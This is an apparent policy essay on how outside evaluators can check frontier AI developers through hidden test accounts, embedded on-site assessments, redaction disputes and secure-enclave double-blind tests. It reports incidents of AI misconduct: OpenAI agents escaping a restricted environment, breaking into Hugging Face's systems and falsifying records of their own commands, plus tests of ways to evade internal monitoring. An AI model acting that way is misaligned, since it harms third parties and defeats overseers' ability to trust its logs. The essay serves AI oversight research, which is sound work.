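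Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that many countries have with the International Atomic Energy Agency, nuclear inspectors can ask to see additional locations with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. In the US, according to Charnock and colleagues, regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and have examiners continuously on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. These examples show that short-notice and permanent access are practical, but not how much wrongdoing they uncover.

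Factory and nuclear inspections are an imperfect comparison for AI evaluation. A factory may need weeks to clean up, and nuclear material can leave traces after someone moves it. A developer can switch an account to another model in seconds and may leave no evidence outside its own logs. Limiting notice to two hours could therefore be useless for a test of the model's answers but still valuable for an inspection of training records, which take longer to falsify convincingly. Factory and nuclear inspectors also have legal powers that AI evaluators generally lack.

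### Testing from an account the developer can't recognise

AI evaluators have one advantage over factory inspectors, which is that they can test a released model without visiting the developer. They need an account that can't be traced to them through its name, payment details or network address. They should also write new questions, because the developer could recognise old ones.

One test may not be enough. If a leader switched on a disloyal version of the model one day in five, a test on a random day would have a 20% chance of coinciding with it. Four such tests would have a 59% chance of coinciding with it at least once, and ten would have an 89% chance. The questions would also have to be good enough to expose the behaviour.

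These tests cover only released models with their ordinary safeguards. They may break a developer's terms of use if the evaluator gives a false name or runs prohibited tests. The evaluator and developer could agree in advance to such tests, and the evaluator could leave a sealed list of its accounts with a lawyer. The developer could later use the list to confirm which activity was part of the evaluation.

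### A barrier around evaluators' logs

The developer could also let only a few security staff read evaluators' queries, excluding everyone who trains models, decides on releases or runs the company. Banks similarly keep staff who advise on a merger apart from those who trade shares, so that the traders can't profit from confidential information.

As described earlier, Anthropic already lets only approved reviewers open retained conversations and records each access. These rules are weak protection against an executive, who may be able to appoint the reviewers, dismiss them or order an exception. Protection would be stronger if opening a conversation required two keys, one held outside the company, and if the evaluator automatically received a record of every access.

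This barrier would slow the response to an emergency, such as a model under test reaching a real company's systems. An override is reasonable as long as using it immediately alerts the evaluator and the board. Small developers will find the barrier harder to maintain, because the same few engineers may handle both security and training.

### Taking a warning past management

An evaluator that finds evidence against the chief executive can't rely on reporting it to someone who works for her. When METR found a serious fault in Anthropic's internal monitoring, the company fixed it within 24 hours. But Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix the fault. They recommend taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to the government.

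The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter likewise asks for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards, and for candid one-to-one conversations with staff. An internal audit department could help evaluators reach the board. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), such departments report directly to a company's board or management body. The evaluator should check which, because a department that reports to management gives evaluators no way to bypass management.

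Many AI companies may lack a suitable board committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' published safety policies, and only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board risk committee explicitly responsible for AI safety. Even a good committee may be powerless if the chief executive controls the board.

Governments can investigate and may be able to order changes. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that, at most AI companies, outsiders can ask questions, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can order a bank to act. But a government is a poor recipient for the warning if the model secretly serves that government's leader. The agreement could therefore name two recipients that no single person controls, such as the independent directors and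 a regulator.

### Objections to keeping leaders in the dark

As with the virology test, the developer can't correct questions it never sees. Here, an evaluator's mistake or political bias could lead to a false accusation against a named person. A second evaluator should check the questions beforehand and repeat the test before anyone makes an accusation. Brundage and colleagues call for several independent teams at their highest level of assurance.

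Unannounced work also creates security risks. To the developer's staff, a hidden evaluator sending strange questions can look just like an attacker, and staff who get used to surprise inspections may let in an impostor. Evaluators can reduce these risks by using hidden accounts only for released models with their safeguards on, and without tools that act on the outside world. If security staff block an account, the evaluator should accept losing it and let the holder of the sealed list explain later. For in-person visits, Charnock and colleagues note that the developer may need time to vet people and prepare devices. The developer could do both in advance for a pool of inspectors, without knowing which of them will come or when.

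The hardest objection to answer is that developers can withdraw voluntary access. Charnock and colleagues expect some developers to be less willing to accept spot checks or reports to government, and a leader with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. Evaluators could make refusal more awkward by using lists of 100 names, random document requests and lodged hashes at every company, so that these measures don't imply suspicion of anyone in particular.

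Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that lets a developer block publication of the findings but still requires disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates. If the agreement also required disclosure of the planned end date, a chief executive could still stop the assessment after a request for the May checkpoints, but the public would know that it had ended early.

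## Working inside the developer's offices

To compare checkpoints or read board minutes, as the previous section suggests, evaluators generally need an embedded assessment, in which the developer gives them access to its internal systems, usually at its offices. That access also lets them study how the company uses its own models.

Suppose three evaluators want to check a developer's claim that its staff review every serious alert about its internal AI agents within 24 hours. These agents write code and run experiments inside the company, and monitoring software raises an alert when their actions look harmful. Charnock and colleagues recommend checking whether such alerts reach a reviewer in time, and note that METR's account of its first on-site assessment doesn't mention testing this. An evaluator with only API access could not test it.

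### From vetting to the published report

The developer first vets the evaluators, and so learns their names, past employers and specialities. If they are all experts in network security, its staff can guess what they will look at first. The developer may also want a cooling-off period in which the evaluators can't join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point to a US law that bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year, from paid work with an institution they supervised. They argue that with strict enough terms, evaluators could pose less risk to the developer's secrets than its own employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. In return for the vetting, evaluators can see material that the developer would not send to outsiders over the internet.

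Evaluators working in the developer's offices use company laptops. The developer can record the files, searches and programs on these laptops, and people in the office can see whom the evaluators talk to. Thefts like that of METR's API key are also less likely, because the team works only on the company's machines. Evaluators who sit among the staff may notice things they would not have known to ask about, so a developer may prefer to put them in a separate room, away from teams whose work is outside the assessment.

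Each time evaluators request access to a system, the developer learns what they want to examine and when they became interested in it. In the example, they would ask for the database of alerts, the rules that send alerts to reviewers, and a way to run test activity through the live monitoring system. The developer could instead build a copy of the monitoring system for evaluators to test remotely, but the developer's internal systems change constantly, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the copy still matched the original.

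A liaison can tell the evaluators which database holds the alerts and who maintains it, information that might otherwise take days to find. When nobody suspects the company's leaders, this help usually outweighs the drawback of the liaison learning what the evaluators are asking about.

Interviews provide information that nobody has written down. An engineer might mention that alerts pile up at weekends, and the evaluators could check this by comparing review times in the database. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff may tell on-site evaluators things they would not put in writing, including worries they haven't raised with managers. The developer can learn what the evaluators asked from anyone who took part, or directly if a manager or company lawyer attends.

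To write their report, the evaluators have to take notes and results out of the building, and the developer may want to screen them first. Hospitals and statistics agencies similarly let researchers analyse confidential records on a secure system and check the results before releasing them. But a developer that screens raw notes will also see the evaluators' suspicions, unfinished analyses and sources. An independent lawyer could screen the notes instead, or hold them until the assessment ends, though either would slow the work.

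Finally, the developer reads the draft report. It can correct mistakes, ask for redactions and prepare its reply, and the evaluators benefit because people who know the systems well check their work. The tests are over by then, so showing the developer the whole argument does little harm unless the evaluators plan to repeat the tests. What the developer can remove from the report matters more at this stage than what it can see.

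### Protecting secrets without following the investigation

Charnock and colleagues list several ways to stop evaluators from leaving with trade secrets. The developer can supervise them, limit their permissions, log their activity, check that they stay within the agreed scope and screen whatever they take away. All these measures also show the developer what the evaluators are examining. An API's query log contains the evaluators' questions, while a log of on-site work can also show which document prompted a question and which ideas they dropped.

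Even a well-meaning developer can distort the results by acting on what it sees. Suppose 20 of the monitoring software's 200 alert rules are faulty. The evaluators test 20 rules at random and find two faulty ones, as they would on average. Engineers following the log repair both. The company is slightly safer, and the evaluators find no faults when they retest the same 20 rules. But 18 of the other 180 rules are still faulty, so the fault rate among them is still 10%. The evaluators should publish their first result and use rules they haven't yet tested for any retest.

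Testing the reviewers is more delicate. To see how well the system responds, the evaluators might have an agent take 50 harmless actions that ought to raise an alert. If 40 of them do, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The evaluators can also measure how long staff take to review those 40 alerts. Reviewers who know about the test will probably respond faster than usual, but if nobody in the company knows, security staff may shut down important systems over a false emergency. One solution is to give the list of actions to a single security manager who doesn't review alerts, and to keep the reviewers out of the evaluators' activity log.

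The developer can often protect its data without watching every step of the evaluators' work. For example, it could copy a year of alerts onto a computer with no network connection, let the evaluators search them freely, and inspect only what they take off the computer. The developer would then know which data the evaluators had, but not which alerts interested them. This won't work for tests on live systems, because engineers need a record of the evaluators' commands in case something breaks. The barrier around evaluators' logs described in the previous section could also cover that record.

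### What evaluators have been able to do on site

Embedded assessments of frontier developers began in March 2026. METR has done most of them, including two with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if those systems work against their developers. The table lists five of the main arrangements.

| Assessment | People and time | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
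| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Internal monitoring and security systems, with help from staff | Covered only some of those systems |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days on site | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | Could not query the model involved or directly access infrastructure data |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | About 15 interviews, internal data and a private risk report | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
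| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six people | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Access has an agreed scope, and OpenAI may request redactions |

In the March pilot, a METR researcher looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. METR (2026) reports that he found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None seriously undermined the main claims in the company's published risk report.

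The researcher also wrote a test that would have been hard to write without inside knowledge. It contained 16 good and 16 bad ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, and models had to tell them apart. The best model got 59% right, only about one standard error above guessing, while a human specialist got about 90% of a 12-question sample right. METR expected the test to help Anthropic improve its monitoring. That is a sensible use, but a test is less useful as an independent check on later models when the developer has it.

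Only Anthropic received the full 26-page report, and METR shared a redacted version with some of its staff. Most of the researcher's colleagues therefore could not check all of his work. METR published more detail in May. A detailed public report could weaken the monitoring as well as reveal commercial secrets. The researcher thought the monitoring worked partly because models had little information about it, and such a report could end up in the training data of later models.

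In July and August, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a restricted test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluators planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators could ask how OpenAI had assembled the data and requested a fuller set of transcripts when they found limitations in the first one.

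These six days also show that evaluators can be on site and still lack important evidence. About a tenth of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts the evaluators reviewed, agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their own commands. The evaluators could not question the model to see whether it would act the same way again. They also had too much to read, since the message-board entries alone would take one person more than 3,300 hours at ten seconds each. They relied heavily on AI agents as a result, and these were often unreliable. The analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits.

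In October, METR reported a third on-site project of this kind. One person from each organisation spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and they also found new weaknesses.

The arrangement Anthropic announced that month is larger. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, says the six METR employees have almost the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that the company can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic therefore can't stop a report from appearing, but it can limit how much of the evidence readers see.

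### The November 2026 redactions

The importance of redaction became clear three weeks later, on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work had begun in August, before Anthropic announced the new arrangement.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the benchmark analysis behind this estimate. The main calculation gave a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices of method gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers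 gave 1.4.

In the public version, according to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR found some of the redacted evidence hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

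Anthropic's reason is believable, because information about how a company speeds up its research could help its competitors do the same. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently. Readers can compare METR's estimate with the published benchmark figures, but they can't tell how much the hidden evidence influenced the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the report nevertheless led many people to expect faster progress.

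In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR's access let it also read the private version, which outsiders could not see. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that this version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

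METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) contains a more serious disagreement. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review too, so the published disagreement shows that the company did not use that right to suppress all criticism.

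Some embedded or high-access assessments are less heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the redacted information was not important to METR's conclusions, except where marked. The speed of Anthropic's research is probably more commercially sensitive than most of what that report covered.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

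On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Each assessor gets what OpenAI considers necessary for its evaluation, which may include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

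METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for bad behaviour that the company's own tests missed. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within the run. It has also provisionally agreed to another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo Research will assess whether training rewarded models for undermining their developer's control, whether the models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

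Under a separate rule for interviews, Apollo Research can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal. An engineer's remark about weekend delays would be easy to check against a database. The rule is more restrictive when an employee explains why managers ignored a warning, because there may be no other record of the managers' reasons.

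Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Someone judging a published result from one of the four agreements should therefore check whether the assessor was working for the public or mainly helping OpenAI improve its models.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September, after Anthropic did. OpenAI now describes the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which AI companies promised to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz considers that plausible, but says the accord is a weaker commitment than Altman's pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

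If METR can study only the largest training run, it won't find a problem that first appears in a smaller one. An employee who did similar work could examine the smaller run or ask the person in charge of it.

### How much access evaluators need

Apollo Research argues for employee-level access, because tests on a finished model come too late to catch some of the worst problems. By then, the company may have used the model internally for a long time. Many risks depend on the company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. The Hugging Face incident happened well before release, so in Apollo Research's view no test of the final version could have caught it.

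In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to give evaluators the same access to systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. It also asks developers to host several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. The Forum wants evaluators to be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding when they reach unflattering conclusions.

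The letter would allow only temporary redactions to protect certain interests, including intellectual property and public safety. This is narrower than Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information. But information that could speed up a competitor's research arguably counts as intellectual property, so a developer could follow the letter's terms and still temporarily withhold most of the best evidence.

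Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its approach is to show this material to evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It hopes this will close the gap between what it and the evaluators know about its systems. But when the company withholds the evidence from the public, readers have to rely more on the evaluator's judgement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no standard yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, although the AI Evaluator Forum has begun work on one.

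Greater access also doesn't guarantee a reliable result, as reflected in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). In the earlier example, the evaluators might get the complete database and find that staff reviewed every serious alert within 24 hours. This would confirm the developer's claim, but the database contains only alerts that the software raised, not harmful actions that it missed. To learn about those, the evaluators need a test such as the 50 planted actions, described well enough for another team to repeat it.

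Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, likewise argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if developers ignore the findings when making decisions.

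### Whether evaluators are too close to the company

Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for months may find it harder to criticise them. Some critics think METR was already too close. In September 2026, before Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access to its systems, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered its title question with a flat no.

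Gyges relies partly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also notes that METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. This one arrangement takes up six people, about a sixth of METR's staff.

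Gyges's other concern is money. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but it accepts free tokens. METR says it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing a developer's goodwill could damage its other work. The $400,000 bill for the analysis at OpenAI suggests how valuable free tokens can be. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR from the start, but admits this can't be proved.

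METR's published work is some evidence that it is not too close to Anthropic to criticise it. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the small sample and the wording of a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic has tolerated this public criticism so far, and later gave METR more access. But neither has yet faced a finding that could force Anthropic to abandon a major release, which would put much more pressure on both.

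The staffing problem may ease, since METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But more money from other sources would not solve what Gyges calls the problem of authority, because Anthropic could still end METR's access whenever it chose.

Other evaluators charge for their work. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price, refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company under evaluation, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). This makes the relationship clearer than free tokens do, but an evaluator may still worry about losing a good customer.

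Anthropic is also paying Accenture, a large consulting company, to evaluate it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one contract, but it also helps businesses adopt AI, so readers of its findings should ask what other business it does with Anthropic. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would rule out an evaluator with significant commercial ties of that kind.

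### Inspectors whom companies can't send away

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges calls the comparison badly misleading, because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't opt out of supervision.

In their daily work, though, bank and nuclear inspectors face many of the same restrictions as AI evaluators. Charnock and colleagues write that banks give European Central Bank inspectors a lockable office, workstations and read-only access to relevant systems. The inspectors follow a scope and timetable they set beforehand. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" in a declared nuclear facility, and government representatives may accompany them. A country can also reject a particular inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets.

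Banks and governments can therefore see much of what inspectors examine, but this threatens the inspection less because the law or a treaty obliges them to let it continue. A bank that sees examiners approaching a problem can't cancel their access and wait for a friendlier team. An AI developer that hosts evaluators voluntarily may be able to, depending on the contract, so any record of what the evaluators are looking into is a greater threat to their work.

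Some laws are beginning to require audits. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules. Under such a law, a developer can't refuse to be audited, but it still chooses and pays the auditor.

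## Testing in sealed hardware or through an intermediary

The developer can watch much of what evaluators do on site. For a test that depends on secret questions, such as the 500 on virology, the developer and the evaluator can instead send the weights and the questions to a computer that neither can look inside. They can also entrust the weights and questions to a third party, or the developer can give the evaluator a copy of the weights.

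### The two millionaires

Trask and colleagues explain the sealed computer, or secure enclave, with an old puzzle. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without telling each other how much they have. They agree on a short program that takes two bank balances, names the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts the program in the enclave. They send in their balances only after both have checked that the enclave is running exactly that program. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions. The program returns the model's answers or its score.

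The millionaires need to know that whoever runs the machine can't read their balances. An enclave's processor creates a new key each time the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. No software, including the cloud company's, can read that key. Software inside the enclave also encrypts anything it saves to disk, so someone who removed the disk couldn't read the data.

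They also need to know that the machine is running the program they agreed on, and not one that copies their balances first. Attestation lets them check this. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program. The chip signs the list of hashes, known as measurements, and each party compares it with the list it expects.

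A hash is of little use to someone who doesn't know which software produced it. The software's makers can publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who rebuilds the program gets an identical file with the same hash. The virology evaluator could rebuild the program itself or rely on another organisation to do so. A single honest rebuilder could expose the makers if they had substituted different software.

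Each party also sends the enclave a random number that must appear in the signed report, so a dishonest host can't replay an old report. The report includes an encryption key that the enclave has just created, which lets the evaluator set up a connection that only this enclave can read. The evaluator sends its questions only after every check has succeeded.

These checks still rely on the chip's manufacturer. Intel and AMD keep the lowest layer of software closed, so nobody else can rebuild it. That layer is the same for every customer, which at least makes it hard for a cloud company to single out one evaluator. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave keeps its contents secret unless the cloud company and the manufacturer work together to break it.

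Design mistakes can also undo the protection, because attestation covers only what the enclave measures. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 issues in one enclave-based AI service, eight of them high-severity. One issue was that the system loaded configuration files after the measurement, so a malicious insider could have used them to run other code.

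### Approving code without reading all of it

A program that passes every check can still leak secrets if it contains an instruction to send them somewhere. The enclave therefore runs a stripped-down operating system with no screen, keyboard or remote login, and its programs have little or no ability to send messages out. Each side also has to approve the other's code before anything runs, so that the developer can be sure it won't return the weights and the evaluator can be sure it won't send out the questions.

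Both millionaires can read their whole program. Giving both sides that access is harder in an AI evaluation, because the code that runs a model reveals its architecture and the evaluator's code may reveal how it scores the answers.

Trask and colleagues deal with this by checking the basic operations that programs are built from. The code for running a model consists largely of operations from public libraries, such as adding two grids of numbers, and only the way the developer combines them is secret. The developer can black out the secret parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict confirms that those parts use only operations on an agreed allow-list. The list excludes any operation that could send data over a network or save it where another program might send it. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the hidden code won't leak the evaluator's questions, without knowing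 exactly what that code does. An evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

An allow-list restricts where data can go, but it doesn't guarantee a fair test. A developer could still use only permitted arithmetic to make the model refuse any question that mentions a virus. The model in the enclave could also differ from the one on sale. To check, the agreed program could output a hash of the weights and the code that runs them, to be compared with a hash from the public service. But the public service would need its own attestation, or the provable inference described earlier.

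Testing in sealed hardware may become easier. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing an enclave-based service in November 2026 and that Anthropic had published a white paper on the subject. Public logs can preserve the enclaves' signed reports, so that someone can later check what was running on a given day. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, 2025) had already proposed using enclaves to make safety benchmark results verifiable.

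### GPT-2 and five rows of biology

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the procedure with UK AISI and Anthropic. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own. UK AISI supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions and answers. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100.

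Each side first prepared a mock version of its material, with the same format but invented content. A researcher could use the mock versions to write and test the evaluation code. Both organisations then read and approved the code, and the enclave ran it on the real model and questions.

With everyone on one call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the rest was spent writing the evaluation together and agreeing to it. Staff found so much technical detail hard to follow and asked for something like the padlock that browsers show for a secure website.

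The pilot gave the evaluator's methods little protection. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic could see the code that fed UK AISI's questions to the model. In a virology test, for example, that code might reveal that the evaluator asks each question ten times and deducts marks for wrong answers. The pilot didn't protect the developer's secrets either, since the evaluator could see the model's full architecture. This did no harm because the model was GPT-2, whose architecture was already public.

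### Google's double-blind tests

Google announced the first double-blind tests with real secrets on 27 August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small proprietary model that Google released in 2025.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the first test with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark produced by the industry body MLCommons. AILuminate has public practice questions and hidden ones that developers can't tune their models to. The questions for the pilot came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and were meant to draw out harmful answers on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own private questions about harmful content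 in a Singaporean context.

Both tests used Google's own cloud. In AVERI's test, the enclave had an Intel processor and a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google sent the weights into the enclave, while AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and marked them. Because AVERI marked the answers outside the enclave, its staff could read each one and notice a misunderstood question, which a score alone would not have shown.

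The tests went well beyond the 2024 pilot but fell short of the full scheme in several ways. Google's code for running the model included proprietary operations not found in any public library. Replacing them would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts stayed within an allow-list. Trask and colleagues say AVERI knew about these limits and accepted them.

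The evaluators also couldn't fully verify the software beneath the model. Google publishes the operating system's source code and its expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes a private signing key, so nobody without that key can rebuild the software and get the same hash.

Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. The usual argument for enclaves assumes that a cloud company has little reason to spy on its customer, but here the cloud company was also the developer from whom the evaluators were trying to hide their questions. Although there is no sign that Google looked at the questions, AVERI and the Singapore institute had to trust Google more than they would have with an enclave on another company's cloud and an independent attestation service. The 2024 pilot avoided part of this problem by using Microsoft's cloud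 to test a model from Anthropic.

A security firm could inspect the proprietary code in confidence. Google has allowed this for a different product, Private AI Compute, its sealed service for consumers. Ten NCC Group consultants spent a total of 100 person-days reviewing that service, including the source code of one of its servers (NCC Group, 2025). AVERI could use a similar review to find out whether the proprietary code was able to leak questions, but the review would be expensive, and a later change to the code could make it out of date.

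The paper on the tests gives no scores, so readers can't tell how the model did or compare the results with those of an ordinary API test. It puts the extra computing time at under 5%, but takes that figure from a 2023 article by the chipmaker, Nvidia, rather than from the pilot. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the rest belong to other organisations that took part. OpenMined, which supplied the software, also names Google among its early funders. The paper is good evidence that the procedure works from start to finish on a commercial model, but it provides much less evidence about how well the procedure would resist a developer trying to cheat.

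### What the developer can still see and stop

The developer knows that a test is happening because it has to supply the weights and approve the code. If it also runs the cloud, it can see when the enclave starts, how long it runs, and how much encrypted data goes in and out.

This is less revealing than a query log, because the evaluator can send all the questions in one encrypted file. The text of 500 short questions might take up 300 kilobytes, so the file's size would give a rough idea of how many there are. The evaluator could easily prevent this by padding the file to 10 megabytes, and could hide the test's length by having the program run for a fixed number of hours.

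The hardware can also reveal something about the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single 80-gigabyte chip, which suggests that its weights take up less than 80 gigabytes. If a model runs on many chips, the timing of messages between them might reveal more about its structure. In their report on the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues call for research on this before anyone scales up the method. They also note that people have attacked earlier enclaves by inducing faults in the hardware or observing side effects of its calculations. Such attacks are a particular concern when the developer owns the building that houses the machine.

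An enclave protects the evaluator's questions but gives it no more control over whether or when a test takes place. Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off, but gets no other special power over it. If the developer starts it, the developer could cut a test short, but would do so without seeing the results if only the evaluator received them. The evaluator could instead start the enclave and pay for the machine itself, although the cloud company could still disconnect it. Either way, the developer can decline to approve the evaluator's code. Beers and Toner note that companies using OpenMined's system have so far been able to refuse any question, and suggest that a law could require them to accept important research.

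The developer also loses its usual way of checking that the evaluator isn't misusing the model, though it can regain some protection through the code it approves. For the virology test, it could require a program that accepts at most 5,000 questions and returns a single letter for each. An evaluator could hardly extract a recipe for a pathogen that way, even from a model with no safeguards. For tests with longer answers, the two sides could run a misuse classifier inside the enclave that reports only how many questions fell outside the agreed subjects.

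Evaluators can look for leaks by planting fake secrets in their questions. Miller describes a campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore planted such secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone trying to use them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. The episode doesn't establish how the secrets got out, so it is weak evidence against enclaves themselves. But an evaluator could easily copy the technique, for instance by putting the password to a server it controls in a question and watching for logins.

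### Large models and agents

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is far smaller than the models that evaluators worry about most. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 2,000 gigabytes for its weights, enough to fill 25 H100s, and more memory to run. All those chips have to be part of the sealed system, with encrypted connections between them, and both parties have to verify every machine. Trask and colleagues describe this as the next milestone for their method.

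The hardware is already in commercial use on a larger scale. Google Cloud says it runs part of Apple's private AI service on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in confidential mode, so a sealed test of a frontier model looks feasible. Developers would still have to adapt the software that runs their largest models, and that software may contain even more proprietary code than Flash-Lite's did.

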